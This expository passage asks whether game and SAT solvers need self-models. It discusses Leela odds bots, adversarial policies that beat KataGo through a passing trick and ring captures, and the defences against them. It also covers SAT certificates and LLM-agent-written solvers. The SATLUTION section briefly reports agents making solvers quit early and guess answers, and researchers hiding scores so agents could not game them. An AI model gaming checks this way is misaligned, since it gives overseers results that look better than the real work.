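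The Jerusalem games are weak evidence for this explanation. Untitled players drew 3 of their 14 games and titled players 5 of their 17, so draws were no more common in the weaker group. A performance rating from 17 games has a standard error of roughly 75 points, so the gap between 2321 and 2417 could be due to chance. But the developers see the same pattern in their other odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) notes that participants in a later blitz challenge also found it fairly easy to draw, because the bot usually allowed a repetition when it was still far behind.

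A better opponent model would fix this. According to a comment attributed to Kaufman, quoted by a forum member in *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way* (Blass, 2025), the bot considered neither the clock nor the actual opponent at that time. The clock matters a great deal to the human player. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, the rook-odds bot scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses, a performance of 2909. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests analysing each player's past games to predict their mistakes.

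### Why an opponent model is not yet a self-model

All of these improvements add information about the human. None of them requires the program to represent itself, as long as the human responds only to the position on the board. To see why, combine White's move and Black's reply into a single step:

P(s′ | s, a) = the sum of ρ(b | T(s, a)) over all replies b that lead to s′

This is an ordinary Markov decision process. The human's habits now help determine the transition probabilities, much like the dice in backgammon. These probabilities don't depend on White's policy π, so two programs that make the same move in the same position face the same distribution of replies.

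In a lost position, a solver needs a model of its opponent to get good results, because the rules alone give no reason to prefer one move to another. As in ordinary chess, the solver can benefit from a model of itself only if it makes mistakes.

Search-contempt also models the human rather than the program, although it builds its imaginary opponent from the program's own network and a short search. The frozen shares represent what the human will do, and they would be a self-model only if the program used them to predict its own moves.

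In Carmel and Markovitch's theory, a player consists of a strategy and an opponent model, and the opponent model is itself a player, which may have a model of its own. *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (1996) describes the opponent model as including the opponent's "model of the player". A program that reasons at this level needs a model of itself as its opponent sees it. Leela's odds bots work one level below this, modelling a human who makes mistakes but has no expectations about Leela.

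### Players who study the program

Some of the humans do have such expectations. *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black* describes almost a thousand games against the knight-odds bot, played by a Candidate Master who goes by ArnieChipmunk on Lichess. ArnieChipmunk scored barely 1 percent, but found an opening that led to a favourable endgame, and began resigning most games within a few moves until the bot played that opening again. In the endgame, the bot kept following the same plan, which according to Stockfish wasn't the best defence. ArnieChipmunk repeatedly lost or drew the endgame, improved a little each time, and finally won.

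In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (Blass and Kaufman, 2024), Uri Blass reports playing the first seven moves against the queen-odds bot from memory, since the bot seemed to repeat itself from move four. ArnieChipmunk's method also needed an opponent that would play the same moves again. Players can also improve without relying on the bot's habits. Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the 2026 blitz challenge 20–14 after a losing first day, and may simply have become better at playing with extra material.

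Within one game, these opponents react only to the position. Over many games, they also react to the policy, because ρ depends on what the program tends to play. Suppose Leela has two openings. Against an unprepared human, the first scores 0.8 and the second 0.7. Preparation lowers these scores to 0.4 and 0.3, but the human has time to prepare for only one opening. If Leela always plays the first, the human prepares for it and Leela scores 0.4. If Leela chooses by a coin flip, it averages 0.55 whichever opening the human prepares for. The value of the first opening therefore depends on how often Leela plays it, and can't be determined from the position alone.

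In this example, randomizing with a coin flip scores 0.75 against an unprepared human, less than the 0.8 from always playing the first opening. The first knight-odds bot randomized its first six moves, and Kaufman (2023), in *LeelaKnightOdds*, thought this hurt its results when it picked bad lines. When Blass complained of repetition a year later, Kaufman promised changes to the opening book and perhaps more randomness. The bot had no representation of its own habits; its developers watched for them and made the corrections.

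A program could do this job itself. Game theorists measure how exposed a strategy is by its exploitability, which *StratFormer* (2026) defines as the extra payoff an opponent can gain by countering it optimally, compared with equilibrium play. To calculate this, a program must take its own strategy as an input, so it needs a self-model. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes agents that run this check on each strategy they consider, in games small enough to solve completely. At rook odds, however, the measure is useless because perfect play beats every strategy, which makes them all equally exploitable. The danger comes from people who play far from perfectly but learn a little from each game.

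One could try to restore the ordinary formula by adding all previous games to the problem state. If a human learns only from those games, the record of them determines how the human will reply, and any program with the same record would face the same preparation. The program would still have to consider what each move teaches the human about its later play. The record is also not enough if the human can study the program directly. Kaufman said in 2025 that the queen-odds network was publicly available, while the knight and rook network was private. Anyone with a copy and the bot's settings can search for weaknesses in positions the bot has never reached in a public game, and a machine can do this far faster than a person.

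## Go: changed rules and opponents trained against the program

ArnieChipmunk needed almost a thousand games to find a way to beat Leela's knight-odds bot. In Go, researchers automated this search by training a second program against a leading one until the second program won almost every game. Go is also played under several sets of rules, so researchers can see what happens to a solver when the rules change.

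Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a group comes off the board when it has no liberties, which are empty intersections next to it. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules most programs use, players score a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White moves second and gets extra points, called komi, to compensate. Komi usually includes half a point, which rules out draws.

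The problem state contains the stones, the player to move, whether the last move was a pass, the komi and other rules in force, and the history of the game. Ko rules prevent players from repeating the same positions forever by capturing and recapturing single stones. A common version, superko, forbids any move that recreates an earlier position, so the legal moves can depend on the whole game so far. A capture in Go doesn't make all earlier positions irrelevant, as it does in chess, because players can fill the empty points again.

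Go programs usually receive a shortened history of the game. AlphaZero's network received the current position and the seven before it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the inputs of KataGo, now the strongest open-source Go program, which include the last five moves and a map of the points where ko or superko forbids a stone. Both programs' inputs label stones as the player's own or the opponent's, but "own" only refers to the side to move, like the "w" in a FEN string.

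### A copy as the opponent

AlphaZero learned Go by self-play, starting from random moves. It chose the moves for both sides by search, scored the finished game, and adjusted its network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ_a m(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game and v is the result the network predicted. The share of the search's visits that went to move a is m(a), and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move. The network thus learns to predict who will win and which moves a search will prefer. After 21 million games, AlphaZero beat a version of DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, as Silver and colleagues report. KataGo's first main run used the same basic method and took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors.

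The solver's only opponent in this training is a copy of itself, but the copy is not a self-model. It supplies moves, and any other program that made the same moves would produce the same training games. The network's inputs don't indicate who chose the stones' positions.

The search also uses the solver's own network to suggest the opponent's replies. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out that this makes sense in self-play, because the opponent has the same policy. Against anyone else, the suggestions are candidates for good replies. With enough visits, the search should converge on the best reply, which is the same whoever the opponent is.

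Some of what these networks learn is about the solver. As in chess, v reflects how the program tends to play, including its mistakes. KataGo's network also predicts the opponent's next move, which in self-play is KataGo's own move. Wu never used this prediction to select moves, but a test version without it needed about 1.3 times as much training to reach the same strength. Later versions of KataGo also predict the error of their own evaluations, and the search can give less weight to evaluations with high predicted error. This is a limited self-model, like the record of likely errors that could help a fallible chess program.

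### Changing the rules

Go rule sets differ in komi, in the ko rule, and in whether they allow suicide moves, which remove the player's own stones. Earlier programs of this type generally worked with one board size and one set of rules. Wu varied both at random between training games, on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, and gave the network the komi, the ko rule and the suicide rule as inputs. One network learned to play all the combinations.

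Mathematically, this adds a term r for the rules in force:

P(s′ | s, a, r)

Since r is known, it can become part of the state, which makes the task an ordinary Markov decision process again. Suppose Black has two moves. With perfect play afterwards, one puts Black 7 points ahead on the board and the other 8 points ahead. Both moves win if komi is 6.5, but only the second wins if komi is 7.5. Changing komi changes which moves are correct, but the solver needs only the new komi to find them.

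KataGo has trouble with rules that differ too much from its training. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, the official networks start to play nonsensically on boards more than 30 points wide. Further training was enough to improve play at those sizes. A volunteer spent months training one of the networks on large boards, and in May 2025 released a version that almost always beats the official networks there.

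A program can also learn the rules from experience. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, matched AlphaZero at Go without using a simulator of the game in its search. It learned three functions. The first turns recent board positions into a hidden state, a list of numbers that need not resemble a board. The second takes a hidden state and a move and predicts the next hidden state and any reward. The third takes a hidden state and predicts good moves and the likely result. MuZero looked ahead using only these functions, although the moves it played still had to follow the real game's rules. The second function takes the place of P(s′ | s, a) in the search and, like it, has no input for the solver's policy.

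If the rules changed without warning, a solver would have to infer the change from play. A player who didn't know whether suicide moves were legal would learn that they were when the opponent played one. To handle this uncertainty, a solver needs a better model of the task but not a model of itself.

Rules that depend on the solver could be different. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, starting with two black stones on the board. He lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points after 290 moves. This was the first time a professional had beaten KataGo in an official game (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He won the third by 11.5 points (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*).

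Players use handicaps to even out a difference in strength, so the starting position here depended on how well KataGo plays. But once the stones were on the board, that fact was irrelevant to choosing KataGo's moves. It would matter only to a program designed to do well in future matches too, which might win narrowly to get a smaller handicap next time.

Shin's wins don't show that KataGo has a particular weakness, because even a perfect White player would probably lose to a perfect Black player from that start. The attacks researchers have found are much stronger evidence of one. A human using one of these attacks won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone handicap.

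### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a program, which they call the adversary, to beat KataGo. It could place stones or pass like any other player. It also had what they call gray-box access, so it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. The adversary started from a random network and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, while KataGo did not learn from these games. To give the adversary a chance of winning at first, the researchers began with early, weaker versions of KataGo, then moved to later ones and let them search more.

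The adversary's search works like AlphaZero's, except that on KataGo's turns it draws a move at random from the probabilities KataGo's network gives. This is the averaging equation from odds chess, with KataGo's own policy in place of a model of human play. It models KataGo perfectly when KataGo doesn't search and underestimates KataGo's strength when it does. Another version simulates KataGo's search in full, which takes far more computation. When KataGo examined 8 positions per move, one early adversary beat it in 88 percent of games with the full simulation and 15 percent without.

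That early adversary exploited passing. It took one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo had far more territory. KataGo treated the game as over and passed, and the adversary passed too. Under the scoring rules used, the scattered stones cancelled much of KataGo's territory, so KataGo lost. This worked in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, and the adversary needed only 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

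Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could no longer pass too early. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They repeated the training against it and got a second adversary, which uses a different trick and also beats the original KataGo. It still won most of its games when KataGo searched far more:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
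| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware. The adversary took about 14 percent as much computation to train as KataGo, yet it plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

The adversary places a few stones that look doomed, and KataGo surrounds them with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring but doesn't detect the danger, and it often estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until one move before the capture. *Game analysis*, by team member Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, describes a typical game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above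 90 percent by move 9 and then fell into a trap that a human would easily see.

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help, winning more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The nine-stone game was one of these human attacks. Other people have since beaten several strong Go programs in the same way. The adversary also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although it had trained only against KataGo and chose its moves on the false assumption that they would play like KataGo.

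### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where such an attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further. It won 47 percent of games when the network used 4,096 visits per move, and 7 of 40 games when the network used 100,000.

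Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks that had received more of this training, and tested two defences of their own. In the first, they trained KataGo against each new adversary and then trained the adversary again, for nine rounds. In the second, they trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They did this because KataGo used a convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points layer by layer, and its developer had suggested that this might explain why it misjudges large rings.

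| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
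| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same project. The separately trained attack used less than 5 percent of the defended program's training computation, but as the table shows, it nearly stopped working with more search. The defences made attacks harder, and those trained against particular attacks worked well against them. But they failed against new attacks, most of which were variations on the ring that look minor to a human.

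The gift attack is different because it depends on the superko rule. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but superko forbids the recapture. KataGo misjudged the rule's consequences even though it had trained under superko and its input marks the points where superko forbids a move.

*ResTNet*, another defence from 2024, argues that programs like KataGo need a better understanding of the whole board, and combines the two network types. Tseng and colleagues report that the hybrid was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

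KataGo's *Extra Networks* says that training to fix blind spots continued through 2025, and that neural networks remain weak at judging very large groups in Go. In August 2026 the KataGo project began switching its self-play to transformers, which are stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks. Its training run has produced more than 106 million games. The project's strength ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they may not reveal a weakness that all the networks share. Nobody seems to have published an attack on the new transformers. The 2024 experiment suggests that changing the type of network won't be enough by itself to fix the blind spots, but the new networks also learn from many more attack positions than the program in that experiment did.

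### Why a perfect player has nothing to fear

Wang and colleagues measure a policy's weakness by its exploitability. In symbols:

exploitability(π) = V − min_σ u(π, σ)

V is the minimax value, σ is any policy the opponent might use, and u is the solver's expected result. If π always chooses a move that preserves the minimax value, no opponent can reduce the result below V, so the exploitability is zero.

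This measure distinguishes programs in an even game of Go, though it was useless at rook odds. With komi at 6.5 and no draws, one colour can always force a win, so a perfect program that played each colour equally often would win at least half its games against any opponent. KataGo won 27 of 1,000 games against the adversary at 4,096 visits.

An adversary could study a perfect Go program's code for years without finding a weakness to exploit. The program also wouldn't need to randomize its moves, as players often must in games with hidden information such as poker. The adversary does react to KataGo's policy, since it trains against that policy and consults it during the game. But this reaction can hurt KataGo only because KataGo makes mistakes.

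KataGo makes these mistakes partly because it trains by self-play. Earlier researchers had reason to hope that self-play would remove such weaknesses, since idealized versions of it provably lead to a policy that nobody can exploit. In practice, a copy that misjudges rings is unlikely to attack one, so these positions seldom come up and the network learns little about them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only one opponent, which is equally strong and reasons the same way, discourages exploration.

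### Would a self-model have helped?

A forecast of its own later moves would not have helped KataGo much. The search already uses KataGo's network to suggest moves for both sides, and near a ring of stones those suggestions probably match what KataGo would play. But KataGo evaluates the resulting positions incorrectly. A better forecast would show that KataGo will leave the ring undefended, but not that this loses the game.

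A record of its own errors would be more useful to KataGo. With a record of misjudging rings, it could avoid building them or search longer when one appeared. The record might also cover the variations that retraining missed, because a general warning about rings would apply whatever their size or the stones inside them. But somebody has to discover the errors first, and KataGo's confidence gave little sign of them. Its predictions of its own error probably wouldn't have helped either, because they come from the same self-play games, in which rings are rare.

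Developers can also use the lost games to correct the evaluation directly. When retrained on ring positions and their outcomes, the network learns that a ring-shaped group can die. It still takes the same inputs, none of which describes KataGo. The project did something similar for the 9-by-9 board in 2023, when it trained a special network on large collections of positions that its main networks had badly misjudged.

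An error record could still be useful where retraining fails to generalize, as it did after nine rounds. But humans defend against these attacks by counting the ring's liberties, which Tseng and colleagues say novices can easily learn to do. They don't need to know which mistakes they are prone to. KataGo lacks an understanding of Go that a beginner can acquire, and a self-model would work around that gap.

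The nine-round experiment contains a representation of the solver, because each adversary trains against a frozen copy of KataGo and uses it to predict KataGo's moves. The copy helps to find weaknesses, but it is part of the training process. When the defended KataGo chooses a move, it has no access to the copy or to any description of how the adversary beat it.

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest ways of generating varied attacks with less computation, and training methods that use a population of different opponents. They also propose defences that update the program while an adversary is still learning to exploit it. The adversary would then no longer face a fixed policy, so a weakness it found in one game might be gone by the next.

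## SAT: a formula has its answer before any solver runs

A SAT solver has to find values that make its formula true or show that none exist. It has no opponent, so it faces nothing like the adversaries that beat KataGo.

Solvers expect formulas in a standard form. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals with "or", and a formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", here is a formula with three variables:

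(¬a ∨ b), (¬a ∨ c), (¬b ∨ ¬c)

The first two clauses mean that if a is true, then b and c must be true as well. The third means that b and c can't both be true. In the file that a solver reads, numbers stand for variables and minus signs for negation, and each clause ends with a 0:

```
p cnf 3 3
-1 2 0
-1 3 0
-2 -3 0
```

The top line gives the number of variables and the number of clauses. This short file is the entire problem state. The three variables have eight combinations of values, and the formula is satisfied by the three in which a is false and b and c are not both true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ combinations, so checking them all soon becomes impractical, but the formula is still either satisfiable or not.

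*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) defines the correct outputs as a set R of pairs (x, y), where x is a formula and y is either an assignment of values that satisfies x or a proof that none exists. Like the transition function in chess, R does not depend on the solver.

SAT is useful because engineers can translate many other problems into it, such as whether two circuits always give the same output or which versions of software packages work together. Solvers can handle some formulas with millions of variables and clauses, but some small formulas are extremely hard.

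### How a solver learns from a conflict

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The three-clause formula is enough to show how it works.

The solver starts with a guess, called a decision. Suppose it sets a to true. It then propagates, which means that whenever only one literal can still make a clause true, it sets that literal to true. The clause (¬a ∨ b) forces b to be true, and (¬a ∨ c) does the same for c. Both literals in (¬b ∨ ¬c) are now false, which is a conflict.

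Next, the solver analyses the conflict by tracing the forced values back to their causes. It uses a rule called resolution. If one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, the solver can drop that variable and combine the remaining literals into a new clause:

(¬b ∨ ¬c) and (¬a ∨ c) give (¬a ∨ ¬b)

(¬a ∨ ¬b) and (¬a ∨ b) give (¬a)

The solver learns the clause (¬a) by adding it to its list. It then backjumps, undoing decisions back to the point where the new clause forces a value. Here it returns to the beginning and sets a to false. If it had made fifty unrelated decisions before trying a, it would undo those too, because a has to be false whatever they were. Only (¬b ∨ ¬c) remains. The solver sets b to true, propagation makes c false, and the formula is satisfied.

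A solver also restarts from time to time. It drops all its current decisions but keeps the clauses it has learned, so it can use them to make different early decisions. If a conflict occurs when no decisions are left to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable.

Solvers guide this process partly with records of their own search, such as activity scores for variables in recent conflicts and restart schedules. These records are limited self-models, and they affect only how long the search takes.

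### What the learned clauses describe

Every clause learned this way follows from the formula. To see why resolution is safe, take two true clauses, (x ∨ A) and (¬x ∨ B), where A and B stand for the remaining literals. If x is false, A must be true, and if x is true, B must be true. Either way, (A ∨ B) is true. The same argument covers later clauses, which the solver may derive from earlier learned ones. For a formula F and learned clauses c₁, c₂ and so on, Iser and Schreiber (2025), in *Practical SAT Solving*, write this as

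F ∪ {c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁} ⊨ cᵢ

where ⊨ means that whatever satisfies the left side also satisfies the right.

The clauses a solver learns do depend on the solver. If it starts the example by setting b to true, propagation makes c false and then a false, which satisfies the formula before the solver has learned any clauses. The formula still implies (¬a), but the solver didn't need to learn it in this run.

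Parallel solvers run many searches on the same formula and pass learned clauses between them. A clause learned in one search is valid in all the others, even if they made completely different decisions. In the 2026 SAT Competition, a parallel solver called mallob-quick solved 300 formulas on 32 processor cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds per formula, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). The best sequential solver solved 276 with a limit of 5,000 seconds.

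A learned clause is useful to any solver working on the formula, because it contains no information about the solver that found it. By contrast, a record that KataGo misjudges rings of stones would be useful only to programs with the same weakness.

### Checking an answer without the solver

A solver can output "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown". As SAT Competition's *Output Format* specifies, a solver that finds a satisfying assignment lists it as literals. For the example, it can print

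`v -1 2 -3 0`

which means that a is false, b is true and c is false. Anyone can check this by going through the clauses and finding a true literal in each. The list is a certificate, because the check doesn't require trusting the solver.

Certifying that a formula is unsatisfiable takes more work. Add two clauses to the example, (a ∨ b) and (a ∨ c). Now b and c must both be true whatever the value of a, which contradicts (¬b ∨ ¬c). In DRAT, a standard proof format, the proof is two lines long:

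```
-1 0
0
```

The first line adds the clause (¬a). To check it, a separate checking program assumes that a is true and propagates. This makes b and c true and leads to a conflict, so a must be false. The second line adds the empty clause, which has no literals and so can't be true. The checker sets a to false and propagates again. The two new clauses make b and c true, which leads to another conflict, so no assignment can satisfy the formula.

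This test is called reverse unit propagation. A CDCL solver can produce most of its proof by writing each clause to a file as it learns it. Lines that start with "d" delete clauses the proof no longer needs, which keeps checking fast.

DRAT also permits some clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as adding them can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable x as shorthand for "a and b". The clauses that define x don't follow from a formula that doesn't contain x, but any assignment that satisfies the formula also satisfies these clauses once x is set to the value of "a and b".

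The competition's main track requires certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers. In 2025, solvers had 5,000 seconds per formula and checkers had 45,000 (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*). A formula counted as unsolved if checking its proof took too long, and the organizers disqualified any solver that produced an incorrect satisfying assignment. To check a proof, one program fills in details the solver left out, and a second, formally verified program checks the result, much as a proof kernel does in formal mathematics.

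The two kinds of certificate can differ enormously in length. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to settle a question about colouring whole numbers red or blue. They wanted to know whether one can always avoid giving the same colour to three numbers with x² + y² = z², such as 3, 4 and 5. Their formula has a variable for each number, true for red and false for blue, and two clauses for each such triple. For 3, 4 and 5, these are

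(v₃ ∨ v₄ ∨ v₅), (¬v₃ ∨ ¬v₄ ∨ ¬v₅)

so at least one of the three numbers is red and at least one is blue.

A colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and the certificate is a list of colours. No colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The formula for 7,825 has about 6,500 variables and 19,000 clauses, and its DRAT proof takes up about 200 terabytes. The solvers needed about two days on 800 processor cores to find the proof.

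### Formulas built from the solver's own code

A SAT formula can describe a computer program. Its variables represent the contents of the computer's memory at each step, and its clauses represent the rules for moving from one step to the next. If we limit the number of steps, we can write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the program produce a given output. The program can be a SAT solver, so a solver may be given a formula that contains its own code.

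Stephen Cook used this kind of translation in 1971 to prove that SAT is NP-complete. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Every problem in NP can be translated into SAT, so a polynomial-time program for SAT would make P equal to NP. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

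If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time program fails on some formulas. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, showed how to use the program's code to find such formulas. Their basic result applies to a deterministic program B that answers "yes" or "no" to whether a formula is satisfiable and takes at most nᵃ steps on formulas of length n, for a known constant a. The procedure receives n, a and the code of B, and outputs at most three formulas. If P differs from NP, B gives the wrong answer on at least one of these formulas for infinitely many lengths n.

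The construction has three steps:

1. **Build a search program S that uses B.** Given a formula x, S runs B on it and outputs "no" if B does. If B answers "yes", S creates two versions of x, one with the first variable set to false and one with it set to true, and runs B on both. It continues with a version that B accepts until every variable has a value. S outputs "yes" only if these values really satisfy x. If B accepts a formula but rejects both of its versions, S stops and reports an error along with all three formulas. B must be wrong about at least one, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when one of its two versions is. If S reaches the end but the values don't satisfy x, it reports the last formula, which B accepted although it is false.
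2. **Turn a statement about S into a formula.** The statement is that some satisfiable formula of length n exists for which S doesn't output "yes". This belongs to NP, because one can check an example by checking an assignment that satisfies it and then running S. Cook's translation therefore produces a formula, φ, that is satisfiable exactly when the statement is true. The procedure pads φ to a fixed length greater than n.
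3. **Run S on φ.** If S reports an error, the procedure outputs the formulas S reported. If S outputs "no", the procedure outputs φ itself. If S outputs "yes", the assignment it found contains a satisfiable formula x on which S fails. The procedure then runs S on x. This time S can't output "yes", so it either reports an error, and the procedure outputs the reported formulas, or outputs "no", and the procedure outputs x.

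If S fails on a satisfiable formula of length n, then φ is satisfiable, so B is wrong if it rejects φ. If S instead finds an example x, x is also satisfiable, so B is wrong if it rejects x. In the remaining cases, S has found a contradiction in B's answers. If P differs from NP, S fails on satisfiable formulas at infinitely many lengths. Since S runs in polynomial time, it can't solve SAT, and it can fail only by missing an assignment that exists. If it failed at only finitely many lengths, adding a table of those formulas would correct it.

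Two very bad solvers illustrate the procedure. If B always answers "no", S does too, and the procedure outputs φ, which is satisfiable. If B always answers "yes", S may use those answers to choose values that don't satisfy the formula. It then reports a formula with no variables left that is plainly false, although B called it satisfiable.

The search program is necessary because B's only mistakes might be on unsatisfiable formulas. Confirming such a mistake means showing that the formula is unsatisfiable, and nobody knows a short check that works for every formula. S avoids this problem because it outputs "yes" only when it has a satisfying assignment.

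The result covers infinitely many lengths, but not all of them, and the procedure doesn't identify which one of its three formulas B gets wrong. The procedure's running time is at most a fixed power of n, with an exponent that grows with the square of a. The procedure also needs B's code, not just its answers, because φ contains a description of B's computation.

Gutfreund and colleagues also turn the procedure into a random generator of formulas. For infinitely many lengths, B is wrong on a formula from this generator with probability at least 1/6. They prove a similar result for solvers that use random numbers. Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* raises the error rate in that case to just under 1/3.

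CDCL solvers have no polynomial limit on their running time, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. It does apply if someone stops a deterministic solver after nᵃ steps and counts an unfinished search as "no". If the solver has no bugs, it is then wrong only on satisfiable formulas it didn't solve in time.

### Describing the solver without being affected by it

The formula φ contains a complete description of B, but B is still outside the problem. Whether φ is satisfiable depends on the code in the formula, not on the program solving it, so the correct answer is the same for any other solver. If B's developers fix a mistake in B, φ still describes the old version, and the answer to φ stays the same.

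B's attempt to solve φ doesn't affect the answer either. φ describes what B does on formulas of length n, and φ is longer than n. Even a formula that described B's run on that same formula would have a fixed answer, because B is deterministic and the formula specifies B's code. Another program could get the answer right even if B always got it wrong.

Recognizing its own code therefore wouldn't change what B has to output. It also wouldn't prevent the failures that the theorem predicts, because the theorem covers every polynomial-time program, including one with a complete model of itself.

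A small change to the original example does create feedback. Suppose someone adds the clause (a) to the three-clause formula if the solver runs for more than a minute. The original formula is satisfiable, but the added clause forces a to be true, which leads to the conflict described earlier and makes the formula unsatisfiable. The correct answer is now "satisfiable" for a solver that finishes within a minute and "unsatisfiable" for a slower one, even though the file doesn't describe the solver.

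Feedback can also affect which formulas a solver receives. If someone applied the 2007 procedure to each new version of B, B's policy would help determine the next formula, much as Leela's habits determine which openings people prepare for. But each formula would still have a fixed answer once it was written.

A formula can also be hard for many solvers without being designed to defeat any of them. Gutfreund and colleagues prove that one fixed generator produces formulas on which every efficient program sometimes fails, assuming that problems in NP are also hard for randomized programs. But the generator takes slightly more than polynomial time, and the guaranteed error rate may fall slowly as the formulas get longer.

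### Solvers written by language-model agents

Since 2025, AI agents have improved SAT solvers by studying how they perform. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents SATLUTION, a system that started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT competition. One language model planned changes and another edited the code, over 70 rounds. After each round, the new solver had to compile and handle 115 easy formulas. A stricter test then checked its satisfying assignments and DRAT proofs. If it passed, 800 computers ran it for about an hour on the 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, and the agents used the results to plan the next round.

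Yu and colleagues then tested the best versions on the 2025 competition's formulas, which the agents had not used:

| Solver | Solved in SATLUTION's tests | Solved in the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Best SATLUTION version | 347 | did not enter |
| Second-best SATLUTION version | 345 | did not enter |
| Third-best SATLUTION version | 344 | did not enter |
| AE-Kissat-MAB, 2025 winner | 334 | 327 |
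| Kissat-public, 2025 runner-up | 331 | 321 |

The two columns differ because Yu and colleagues used different hardware. They describe the 2025 winner as designed by humans, but Green and colleagues list it among the solvers that language models helped improve.

The checks were essential. In early tests without fixed rules for the agents, some changes made the solver stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable. Of the 20 versions from those tests, 7 failed and 8 were much slower. Yu and colleagues also withheld the official competition score from the agents for the first 33 rounds, because they worried that the agents would find tricks that raised the score without improving the solver in general.

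Green and colleagues had agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write new solvers from scratch for 189 families of related formulas, one solver per family. The agents could study 80 percent of the formulas in each family, and the researchers tested the solvers on the rest. A solver cost $37 on average and took about an hour and a half to produce. On 64 percent of families, the new solver scored better than whichever of four recent competition winners had done best on the formulas the agents studied. On average, it improved the competition score, which combines running time with a penalty for unsolved formulas, by a factor of 12, or 5 if checking time is included.

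Many of these solvers recover the original problem from the clauses. One recognizes formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by showing there are more rooks than rows. The certificates exposed a bug in another solver, which dropped any minus sign at the end of a 64-kilobyte block of input.

The 2026 competition had separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which could not win the regular prizes, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. Green and colleagues report that a solver built from more than a hundred of their prototypes won the "SAT track", by which they probably mean the ranking for satisfiable formulas. Another solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, won the main track overall.

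In both projects, the agents have information about the solver that the finished solver doesn't receive when it runs, since its only input is a formula. The agents need some representation of how the solver behaves because their task is to improve it. SATLUTION's agents, for example, write down how they expect each change to affect performance, then compare this with the results.

The agents can build some of what they know into the solver. About 97 percent of the specialized solvers check whether a formula has the structure they were built for, and can return "unknown" if it doesn't. The check reflects what the solver can handle, but it examines only the formula. It can also be too narrow. In one family, the test set contained a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, and the agent had studied none like it. The specialized solver scored 10,000 times worse than the general-purpose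 solver on that family, but 14 times better once the researchers removed that formula.

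## Formal proof: the checker does not ask who found the proof

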